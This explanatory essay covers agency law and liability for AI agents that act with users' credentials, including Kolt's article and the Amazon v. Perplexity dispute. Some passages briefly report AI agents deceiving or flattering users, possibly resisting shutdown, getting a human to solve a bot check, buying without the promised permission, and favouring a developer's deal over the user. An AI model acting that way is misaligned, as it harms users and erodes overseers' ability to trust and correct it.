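# Agency Law and Liability for AI Agents That Act With Their Users' Credentials

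## What is delegated authority, and can software hold it?

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. It determines when an employee, a broker or a lawyer can legally commit the person they represent, what the two owe each other, and which of them an outsider can hold to an agreement. Lawyers are now asking how far those rules apply to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. OpenAI released its first AI agent, Operator, in January 2025. It worked through a web browser, typing, clicking and scrolling much as a person would. Legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) notes that it could, among other things, order groceries and book restaurant tables and flights. Similar products now shop from inside their users' accounts, and some websites object. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled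 on one such dispute, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Most of the scholarship is also American.

In law, "agent" has an older and narrower meaning. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. A program can be called an AI agent whether or not it meets that definition.

### Full credentials and scoped authority

The simplest way to put an AI agent to work is to give it full credentials, meaning the user's own password or a session she has already logged in to. Perplexity's shopping assistant works this way. According to *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), it runs through the browser on the customer's own computer and uses her Amazon account with her permission. Perplexity chose not to send the line of text that would have identified the assistant to Amazon as an AI agent. Amazon's engineers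 found ways to recognise the assistant from its network traffic, but nothing in the login itself distinguished it from the customer.

The login also lets the AI agent do anything the account lets its owner do, such as spend from a saved card, change the delivery address or read five years of past orders. Any narrower limit the user intended appears only in her instruction to the software, which the shop never receives.

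With scoped authority, the user instead grants a separate, revocable permission limited to stated actions, amounts or periods, and someone other than the AI agent can check it. Wu points to payment networks that now verify an AI agent's mandate from the customer, and to shared technical standards for such purchases, one from Google and another from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. A mandate capped at $40 could let the network refuse a larger charge before any money moved, whereas with full credentials the cap would only be an instruction in the agent's prompt.

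Lawyers recognized this gap between power and permission long before software agents. Both Kolt and Wu quote Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed in 1983 that people entrusted with power can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. Orin Kerr, a computer crime specialist whom Wu follows, applies this idea to passwords. In his view, a third party who receives someone's login has narrower rights than the account holder and may use it only as her agent. The law may therefore limit what someone can do with a login even when no technical control does.

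Suppose a user gives an AI agent her login for an online shop and asks it to reorder her usual coffee for under $40. The agent instead buys a $1,900 espresso machine with her saved card.

If the user disputes the order by pointing to an instruction the shop never saw, the shop can point to a valid login and an ordinary order. Errors of this kind have already happened on a smaller scale. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

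### What the law means by authority

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. It is not binding in itself, but courts rely on it heavily. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. It arises when the principal shows assent that another person shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and that person agrees. For example, if a woman asks her neighbour to sell her car for her and he agrees, they have created an agency relationship. The definition mentions neither payment nor a written contract, but it does require both sides to consent, and much of the argument about software concerns that requirement.

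Actual authority is the power a legal agent has because he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that she wants him to act as he does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer tells him to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He picks FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the post at $75. He probably had authority to do so, since the employer stressed the hurry and set no price. An earlier paper by Desai and Riedl adds a $100 limit, in which case an assistant who spends $150 may owe the extra $50 himself. Implied authority covers what an instruction leaves open, but it does not override what the principal spelled out.

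A legal agent lacks actual authority if he "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed", that the principal's grant covered the act. When an AI agent makes a purchase, a court can ask fairly easily whether it would have been reasonable to believe that the grant covered it. It is harder to ask whether the AI agent believed this because, as Kolt notes, researchers have yet to work out what an AI agent "knows" in any sense the law could use.

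Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own conduct, that someone may act for the principal. If a company introduces someone to its suppliers as its buyer but privately forbids orders above $500, a supplier unaware of the limit may hold the company to a $5,000 order. The buyer's own assurances would not be enough without some word or act from the company. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Even after the company dismisses the buyer, it lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the buyer acts for the company.

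A principal ratifies an act by accepting it after someone has done it without authority, and the law then treats the act "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". An employer who learns that her assistant has bought a desk without asking, and who knows the price and keeps the desk, has probably ratified the purchase. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts, and that keeping the benefit is consistent with consent but does not always prove it. She compares the principal to the holder of an option, who can see how the bargain looks now before deciding. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve.

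Ratification may not apply to acts by software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a marketing firm obtained consumers' phone numbers and sent unlawful text messages. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the messages, but the argument failed against four of them because the firm was not their agent and had never claimed to be. An AI agent that uses a user's full credentials does not claim to represent anyone either, since it appears as the user. If it also cannot be a legal agent, then on a strict reading there is no act "by another" for the user to ratify.

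### Can a program be a legal agent?

Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent at common law: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Only a person can be a legal agent, and the Restatement's definition of a person requires the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, which a program lacks. Kleinberger's agency textbook (2011) states the same rule and applies it even to a program that serves as an intermediary.

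Kolt finds the comment less settled than it looks. The words "at present" suggest that the rule could change as technology improves. The drafters also cited only one article in support, by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and did not cite earlier writers who disagreed. One was John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that a computer used like a human agent should get the same legal treatment. DeMott herself, in 2006, likened such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Those comparisons were fair for the software that placed orders in 2006, but they poorly describe a system that reads an open-ended request, makes a plan and chooses among thousands of products.

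A footnote in Kolt's article lists the scholars on each side. Chopra and White, whose 2011 book is the fullest treatment of the subject, favour an agency analysis and suggest that courts could treat programs as "constructive agents", so that agency rules would apply even if the software did not meet every condition. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that agency law is designed for agents who have intelligence and discretion and who sometimes do the opposite of what the principal told them. On that view, the espresso machine is a familiar kind of problem, except that software caused it. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, applies the idea of the constructive agent only to making contracts. Scholz argues that where an algorithm plays a role like a human negotiator's, the company behind it has authorised or ratified the result, even if nobody can explain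 how the algorithm reached it.

On the other side, Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that giving bots actual authority would produce a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Shawn Bayern thinks agency needlessly complicates the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected. His chapter *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020) proposes using agreements instead. People can agree to give legal effect to what a program does, without pretending that it acted on anyone's behalf. Matthew Oliver, in a 2021 article, also rejects agency and applies the ordinary contract rules on offers and mistakes.

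Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, are the most recent opponents. They argue that software cannot consent to anything, so an agency relationship never begins. They add that software does not fear lawsuits or lost pay, which agency law relies on to control human agents. They would still use the doctrine as a list of harms for engineers to design against. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) likewise find that current AI agents cannot give the agreement that agency requires, and note that many scholars would therefore treat the agents' failures as product defects.

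Bellia also relied on the claim that bots do what their programmers tell them without exercising judgment, and Kolt is right that this no longer describes the technology. Advances in technology don't weaken the objection from consent, because it rests on legal capacity. Even a program that can run a business for a month has no legal capacity until a legislature or a court confers it. Supporters of constructive agency can answer that the law often treats something as true when doing so is useful. The question then is whether agency rules would be useful here.

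In a 2021 book on the regulation of AI, Simon Chesterman argued that agency law fails where autonomy is greatest. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, and the hardest AI cases will be those in which the system has gone beyond anyone's direction. The injured party could then sue a human agent, but software cannot be sued or pay damages. Kolt, drawing on Chopra and White, suggests a compromise under which the case for treating software as an agent grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Chesterman's argument directly contradicts this compromise, and it is not obvious how to answer him.

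### Why the label matters

If the AI agent is an instrument, its acts are the user's own. The order for the espresso machine is hers, as if she had pressed the button, and the $40 limit does not bind the seller. She may have other defences, such as mistake, but she cannot plead that her agent exceeded its authority, because an instrument is not an agent in the legal sense.

If a court treats the software like a legal agent, the customer can argue that the purchase fell outside her instruction and so outside any actual authority. The shop will argue apparent authority, but that doctrine fits poorly when the software uses her full credentials, because the shop thinks it is dealing with the customer herself and so has no belief about an agent. The closest rule may be the Restatement's section on undisclosed principals, people whose existence the other side does not know of. Such a principal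 cannot rely on secret limits that an outsider would not have expected.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* compares two cases in which defendants argued, for opposite purposes, that software was more than a tool. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange sued in Singapore, wanted to impute a program's knowledge to the human who used it. Air Canada wanted to escape responsibility for what its chatbot had told a passenger, and called the chatbot "a separate legal entity". The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

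Some proposals treat AI agents partly as tools and partly as legal agents. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 newsletter essay, would make users responsible for AI agents as tools, unless the model wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment" as set by the user agreement and the prompts. That exception is in effect agency law, since a tool has no scope of employment. Courts would also have to decide whether a $1,900 purchase on a $40 errand wildly exceeds that scope.

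Wu reads comment e as pointing instead to the company that runs the program. If a program cannot hold delegated authority, the company can, because it is a legal person and able to consent. Courts can then ask whether the company kept to the task the user gave it. But Desai and Riedl expect providers to offer AI agents under terms of service that disclaim perfect operation, and such providers are unlikely to agree to a fiduciary's duties.

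## What does Noam Kolt's "Governing AI Agents" take from agency law?

Even if a program can never be a legal agent, the rules for legal agents reflect a good deal of experience with delegated work, and Kolt's article draws on it. Kolt had posted a preprint by January 2025, and the *Notre Dame Law Review* published the final version in 2026. He treats the common law of agency as an "analytic lens" and states that he does not examine how the doctrine would apply to AI agents directly, so the article offers no view on whether an AI agent's purchase binds its user.

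In a November 2025 review for the online legal journal Jotwell, Eliza Mik questions one of the article's starting points, that AI agents are actors rather than mere tools. She asks when a tool becomes an actor, and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Kolt can reply that he doesn't need a sharp boundary to analyze AI agents using agency law, since classifying a program as an actor changes nobody's rights. That works for analysis, but a legislature that adopted his proposals would have to say which products they cover.

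Kolt combines agency law with economics. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to a person whose aims differ from hers and whose conduct she cannot fully observe. AI researchers face a similar problem in getting a system to pursue what people actually want, which they call the alignment problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system with an incomplete objective will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme.

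Kolt's main example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In it, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. Profit is easier to measure than fair dealing, so the agent might reach the target by methods the user would never have approved.

### Four problems in one instruction

Before the user hands over her $100,000, she cannot easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop. Afterwards, she may see a profit without learning how the agent made it. Section 8.11 of the Restatement addresses this lack of information. It requires a legal agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know, if he knows that the principal would want them or if they matter to his duties. A human shop manager who discovered that a supplier sold counterfeits would have to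 tell the owner. The rule is hard to apply to software because it is unclear what a program "knows". Kolt adds that AI agents can already deceive people, for instance by strategically withholding information or flattering the user.

The user's instruction also leaves the agent's authority vague. She has not said which platform it may use, what it may sell, which customers it may approach or how it may advertise. Agency law allows for such gaps. A legal agent must obey lawful instructions, but must also interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and sometimes ask her what she wants. One way to get similar behaviour from software is to train "humble" AI agents, which remain uncertain about the user's goals and so are more likely to check. However, each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save. Desai and Riedl note that OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask permission before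 any significant or irreversible step. But the reporter for whom it bought the $31 eggs said it had not asked, and received notice of the purchase from a credit card company.

Loyalty is the broadest duty. Under section 8.01, a legal agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The sections that follow forbid him to take a material benefit from her transactions, support the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for himself or anyone else. These rules spare the principal from listing every way he might take advantage of her.

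Kolt accepts that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, though growing. But the companies that build them certainly do, and an AI agent could use a customer's private information to write targeted advertising or train new models. He considers a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, a duty of confidentiality, and a presumption of disloyalty that the AI agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user. The presumption looks the weakest, because the explanation would come from the system whose honesty is in doubt. Kolt himself notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

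An example from Desai and Riedl shows why limits on authority cannot replace loyalty. A user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One seller offers a model for $300, but the agent buys the identical model elsewhere for $350 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive shop. A spending cap would not block the purchase, since it is within the user's limit. A human agent who did the same for a secret commission would have broken the duty of loyalty.

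Desai and Riedl trace the risk partly to the way developers train models to rank instructions. OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 put the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In one of its examples, a customer asks a store's assistant to buy a competitor's product, and the assistant declines and offers to describe the store's own. Desai and Riedl write that if that assistant were an AI agent, it would be acting, in the legal sense, for the company that deployed it.

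Christina Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that "shadow principals" other than the user undermine the aims of agency law, and proposes adapting the doctrine to deal with them. Kolt can answer that he also asks who the principal is, and that the Restatement has rules for a legal agent who serves several principals at once. Such an agent can handle the principals' conflicting interests by getting everyone's consent, but a user cannot consent to instructions that the developer has hidden from her. Most of the duties Kolt borrows also assume that the user is in charge. Lee's objection therefore seems to call for more than a disclosure rule.

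The agent with $100,000 to invest might also delegate part of the job. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create other AI agents to do parts of a job, and researchers have used the language model GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. At common law, a legal agent generally may not appoint a subagent. He may do so if something the principal has said or done leads him reasonably to believe that she consents, or in an emergency, when he cannot reach her and has to protect her interests.

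Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent cannot take on that responsibility, so the user cannot turn to it as she would to a human agent. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that created it or also to the user, and finds only partial guidance in the existing rules. The problem is more serious when the AI agent has the user's full credentials, because a subagent that receives her login can do everything the first agent could, and she may not know the subagent exists.

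### Why the usual controls may fail

An employer can offer a bonus, check the work and dismiss someone who does it badly. Kolt examines the equivalents for software and doubts that any will work well.

A share of the profits would not make an AI agent try harder. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to value its own funds, but Matthew Oliver, who rejects the agency analysis, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. A customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy because the question was unfamiliar lacks competence, and a reward would not make it more competent.

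Monitoring is difficult because AI agents may work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Business decisions are also hard to judge, even for someone who sees all of them. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have noted that it is circular to ask humans to supervise systems meant to improve on human performance. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they would be open to the same failures. Even when monitoring finds misconduct, someone still has to stop it.

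Enforcement has the same weakness as incentives, because software does not by default value money, freedom or a good reputation. The user can switch an agent off, but that may be expensive once a business depends on it, and some researchers worry that capable systems will resist shutdown. Kolt also cites a contrasting argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI producers may be very sensitive to reputational harm. If so, the companies are a better target for sanctions than their software.

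Desai and Riedl think Kolt looks for control in the wrong place. They start with the harms that agency law identifies and work back to technical measures that would prevent them. They rely largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends another a structured request and gets a structured reply. In their example, a historian asks an AI agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, a price that competing algorithms set on Amazon in 2011 for a book about flies. It places the order, but the card company declines it because the price exceeds her credit limit, a check that doesn't require knowing what the agent believed or wanted.

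Payment safeguards work well against enormous errors but poorly against ordinary ones. A credit limit that blocks a $24 million book will usually let through a $1,900 espresso machine. The identity checks that Desai and Riedl describe establish whose account it is, but not what the user told the software to buy. The alert they suggest for purchases over $250 helps only if the user reads it in time. They also acknowledge that an AI agent able to operate a browser can use whatever a person can use on the web, so it doesn't need an interface built for software.

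Kolt could fairly reply that alerts and spending limits are themselves forms of monitoring and limited authority. Desai and Riedl's stronger objection is that his principles give engineers little they could build.

Desai and Riedl also complain that Kolt neglects the outsiders with whom an agent makes contracts. A legal agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract himself, which gives him a reason to disclose it that software lacks. Desai and Riedl would therefore extend the training that aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless, so that AI agents are also loyal and disclose that they are acting for a user. They concede that agency law does not require this disclosure, but a restaurant or hotel that knew it was dealing with an AI agent could decide whether to accept the booking. Their complaint is largely justified. Kolt worries about harm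 to third parties and to society, but he says very little about the seller who needs to know whether an order binds the user. He mentions apparent authority, the doctrine that protects such a seller, only in a quotation from Simon Chesterman.

### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Because the old controls transfer badly, Kolt proposes three principles for new technical and legal infrastructure.

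Kolt uses "inclusivity" to mean that AI agents should serve more than their users' wishes. The agent in the retail example could satisfy its user while charging some customers unfairly high prices or stocking goods that damage the environment. For guidance, he looks to the law on people with several principals, such as trustees, who may have to treat all their beneficiaries impartially. But he leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them. He also raises, but does not resolve, the case of a single company whose AI agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller.

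Desai and Riedl object that a list of interests without a ranking can leave whoever has to apply it unable to decide. The principle is also in tension with the duty of loyalty, since a user who sends an AI agent to bargain for her wants it to put her interests ahead of the shop's. Agency law sets a more modest limit, since a legal agent need only obey lawful instructions. That would rule out fraud but still allow much of the conduct that troubles Kolt.

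Visibility is easier to put into practice, because developers can make an AI agent record its activity in detail, which employers cannot do with people. Kolt draws on a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for identifiers that reveal when an AI agent is involved, along with real-time monitoring and logs of agents' activity. He also discusses giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. In the Jotwell review, Mik doubts that average users would study technical information about an AI agent even if they had it.

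Kolt welcomes technical tools for monitoring AI agents and claims only that human oversight is not enough on its own. Desai and Riedl see a contradiction because they read him as saying that such monitoring cannot be done. Logs are useful even if no one watches the agent at work. If a user and a provider later disagree about what the user asked for, a reliable log can show the instruction and each step the agent took. Identifiers matter most for AI agents with full credentials, because a website may otherwise mistake such an agent for the customer.

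On liability, Kolt asks who should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care.

Several parties may have contributed to a harm caused by an AI agent, including the model's developer, the company that built the model into a product, and the user. Kolt warns against simply applying agency law, under which a principal's liability for a legal agent's torts (wrongs for which the victim can claim damages) depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. Oliver observed that the operators of AI programs could then escape liability by failing to control them. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical skill to act.

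If the retail agent sold a dangerous product that injured a customer, this approach would probably assign responsibility to the developer and the provider before the user, who wrote only one sentence, though she chose the goal and the budget. The approach helps less when the party best placed to prevent the harm is the least able to pay for it, as a small start-up may be. Kolt does not say which consideration should then count for more.

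Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when liability should arise. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's tort if the conduct was within the agent's actual authority or the principal ratified it. Section 7.05 adds liability for the principal's own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the agent. A comparable rule for AI would apply to the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, and would cover decisions they made long before the harmful act.

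The Restatement limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. If a court asked whether anyone could have foreseen the exact act, the least predictable products would create the least liability. The outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. A provider may not foresee that its AI agent will list a recalled toy for sale, but it can foresee that an agent whose only goal is profit will sometimes sell things it should not. Kolt does not propose a different test.

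For the standard of care, Kolt turns to section 8.08, which requires the care, competence and diligence that legal agents normally show in similar circumstances, and takes account of any special skills. By analogy, an AI agent built for tax work should meet a higher standard than a general assistant that happens to fill in a tax return. One drawback, according to Kolt, is that large developers might avoid specialised products to escape the higher standard, leaving them to companies with less money to spend on safety. Basing the standard on the task, whichever product performs it, would remove that incentive, but Kolt does not develop this option. He cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who hold the related view that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a person.

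### Logins, payments and contracts

Kolt mentions user credentials once, in passing, as something an AI agent can supply to carry out a financial transaction. He does not discuss passwords, or whether a website may turn away an AI agent that logs in with its user's permission. He also does not discuss the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, or the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the model statute on electronic contracts that every state except New York has adopted. When he discusses liability, he asks about harm and borrows rules mainly from tort law. Those rules do not determine whether a user has to pay for something her AI agent ordered by mistake.

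An AI agent that books flights needs login and payment details. In a Jotwell review, Mik asks how many people would give these to an opaque and unpredictable technology, and whether those who do deserve protection. Kolt's approach to liability suggests a partial answer. A user takes a risk by sharing her login, but a provider that asks for full credentials when scoped authority would be enough is often better able to prevent a resulting loss.

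## May an AI agent log in as its user when the website forbids it?

A customer may let an AI agent use her account even though the website wants to keep the agent out. Amazon sued to block Perplexity's shopping assistant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a mainly criminal statute that also allows private lawsuits. A trial judge sided with Amazon, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Amazon would probably lose because the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website refuses permission, and it left websites free to forbid AI agents by contract.

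### The law on borrowed logins

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to deal with hacking. It originally covered only computers that the government used or that held financial or national security data. It now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically every commercial website. Judge Milan Smith writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that a company in Amazon's position must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987, applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access.

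Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2016 suggested that anyone using another person's login risked liability under these laws. In *United States v. Nosal* (*Nosal II*), David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor, and the firm cancelled his access. Former colleagues who were working with him then copied material from the firm's database using the password of his old assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to lend it. A divided panel upheld his conviction. The majority reasoned that once the firm had withdrawn its permission, an employee could not restore it by sharing her password. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, fearing that the same reasoning would make criminals of people who share passwords with their families.

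The other case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, is closer to Amazon's. Power's website gathered a user's contacts from several social networks on one page, and one of its promotions caused messages to go to users' friends within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. The court held Power liable for what it did after the letter, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) stresses that the users had shared their logins voluntarily. The judges compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but turns up at the bank with a shotgun, and the bank does not have to let him in just because his friend gave permission.

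The Supreme Court then narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database and his motive was irrelevant. It called the inquiry "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a part of the system or may not. It left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can.

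Perplexity therefore started in a weak position. Its users had given it permission but the website had clearly refused, which is roughly the situation Power was in when it lost.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to access the Amazon store. Amazon repeated this after the release.

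Perplexity's Comet browser works much like Google Chrome, with an optional AI assistant. When a customer asks the assistant to find her usual coffee, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction. The assistant then carries it out on her computer. Perplexity's servers guide the shopping without contacting Amazon's. The judges thought the clearest account of this process came from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and several allies filed in support of Perplexity.

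Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, indicated at a hearing that the case was close. On March 9, 2026, she granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the assistant off Amazon.com while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon could easily show the $5,000 loss because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

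The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could ask for a longer pause, and the Ninth Circuit granted one (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, March 17, 2026).

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction

The three judges who heard the appeal focused almost entirely on the word "access", which *Van Buren* had defined as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity argued that it had entered nothing. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout, though no one thinks Apple has visited the online store. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. Perplexity had written that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers sent the assistant its instructions.

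The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, including a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," Smith wrote. The Restatement also treats programs as instruments, but the court relied on a statutory definition and a dictionary, not agency law.

A company can break into a computer with a tool, so calling the assistant a tool does not decide the case. The judges therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the assistant to enter Amazon's servers, and answered that the user had entered them with the assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as entry.

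The opinion offers little argument for deciding whether the customer or Perplexity was using the tool. The customer chose the task and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks, so one could as easily say that both were using it. The court seems to have been persuaded by the path of the traffic, which ran only between Amazon and the customer's machine.

*Power Ventures* was the obvious obstacle. Smith wrote that the cases differ "in several respects" but developed only one: the earlier panel had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. He conceded that the earlier opinion nevertheless implied that Power had done so. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* draws a clearer distinction, saying that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. If Cooley is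 right, a provider whose AI agent uses the customer's password in a browser on the provider's own servers looks more like Power than like Perplexity, though the customer might not notice any difference between that provider's product and Perplexity's.

Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), did not fit well either. In that case, a trial court refused to impose liability for a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The extension collected only what appeared on the page during ordinary use, whereas Comet's assistant moves around the site.

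With no close precedent, the judges turned to the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies to civil claims under the CFAA, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges noted that, under Amazon's reading, prosecutors might charge ordinary customers with conspiracy, or with aiding Perplexity's intrusion, for asking an assistant to shop, and they doubted that Congress had intended this. The point is a good one, though it would have applied equally to the Facebook users who let Power use their accounts.

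The California claim failed along with the federal one. Amazon argued that "access" has a wider meaning under the CDAFA. The judges accepted that this might be right, but said the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. They dealt with this point quickly, though a statute that covers causing access could plausibly apply to a company whose servers determine each click.

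The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

In an appeal from a preliminary injunction, the court considers only who is likely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's costs count as loss under the statute. The judges also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether a company could control its assistant so closely that the company itself would be entering the website.

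Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the trial judge's decision "shockingly poor", welcomed the result. But McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* and did not overrule it. In comments on the post, internet law scholar Eric Goldman warns that software providers may become the legally relevant actor once they cross an "undefined and currently invisible line". Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, and Amazon might still do the same.

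Amazon first petitioned for a rehearing of the August ruling en banc, which in the Ninth Circuit normally means before 11 judges. It filed the petition on August 18, according to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026). One of its complaints was that the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing the trial judge's decision. *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Amazon did not want such a ruling to "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law.

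Amazon's better argument concerned a user who tells the assistant to order paper towels without naming a shop. Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, logs in with her stored credentials and clicks through pages that only account holders can see. Amazon argued that this user "never chose to visit the Amazon store", so it makes no sense to say that she was the one who entered it. This is a real difficulty for the panel's reasoning, because the panel described a user who sends the assistant to Amazon. The difficulty is much smaller when a customer asks for her usual coffee from a shop where she has an account.

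On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The request was evidently the petition for rehearing, since no other Amazon request was reported to be pending. Denying rehearing does not mean that the judges endorse the panel's reasoning, but the opinion remains precedent.

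By September 21, Amazon had returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. If Amazon can prove that, and if the statement concerned how the assistant reaches the store, it would cast doubt on the main factual basis for the August ruling, which the judges had tied to the record before them.

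### Whose permission counts?

If a court did find that a provider had accessed the website, it would then have to decide whether the customer's permission was enough to authorize the access. *Nosal II* and *Power Ventures* suggest that it is not once the website has objected.

Orin Kerr's test gives the customer more say. It allows someone with a borrowed password to use it only as the account holder's agent. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) treats a password, unlike a term of use, as a real barrier. A neighbour who logs in at a customer's request to pay her electricity bill is within the law, but he is trespassing if he stays logged in to read her messages. The test also explains the result in *Nosal II* without letting the firm veto all password sharing, because the people who borrowed the assistant's login were working for a rival business, not for her.

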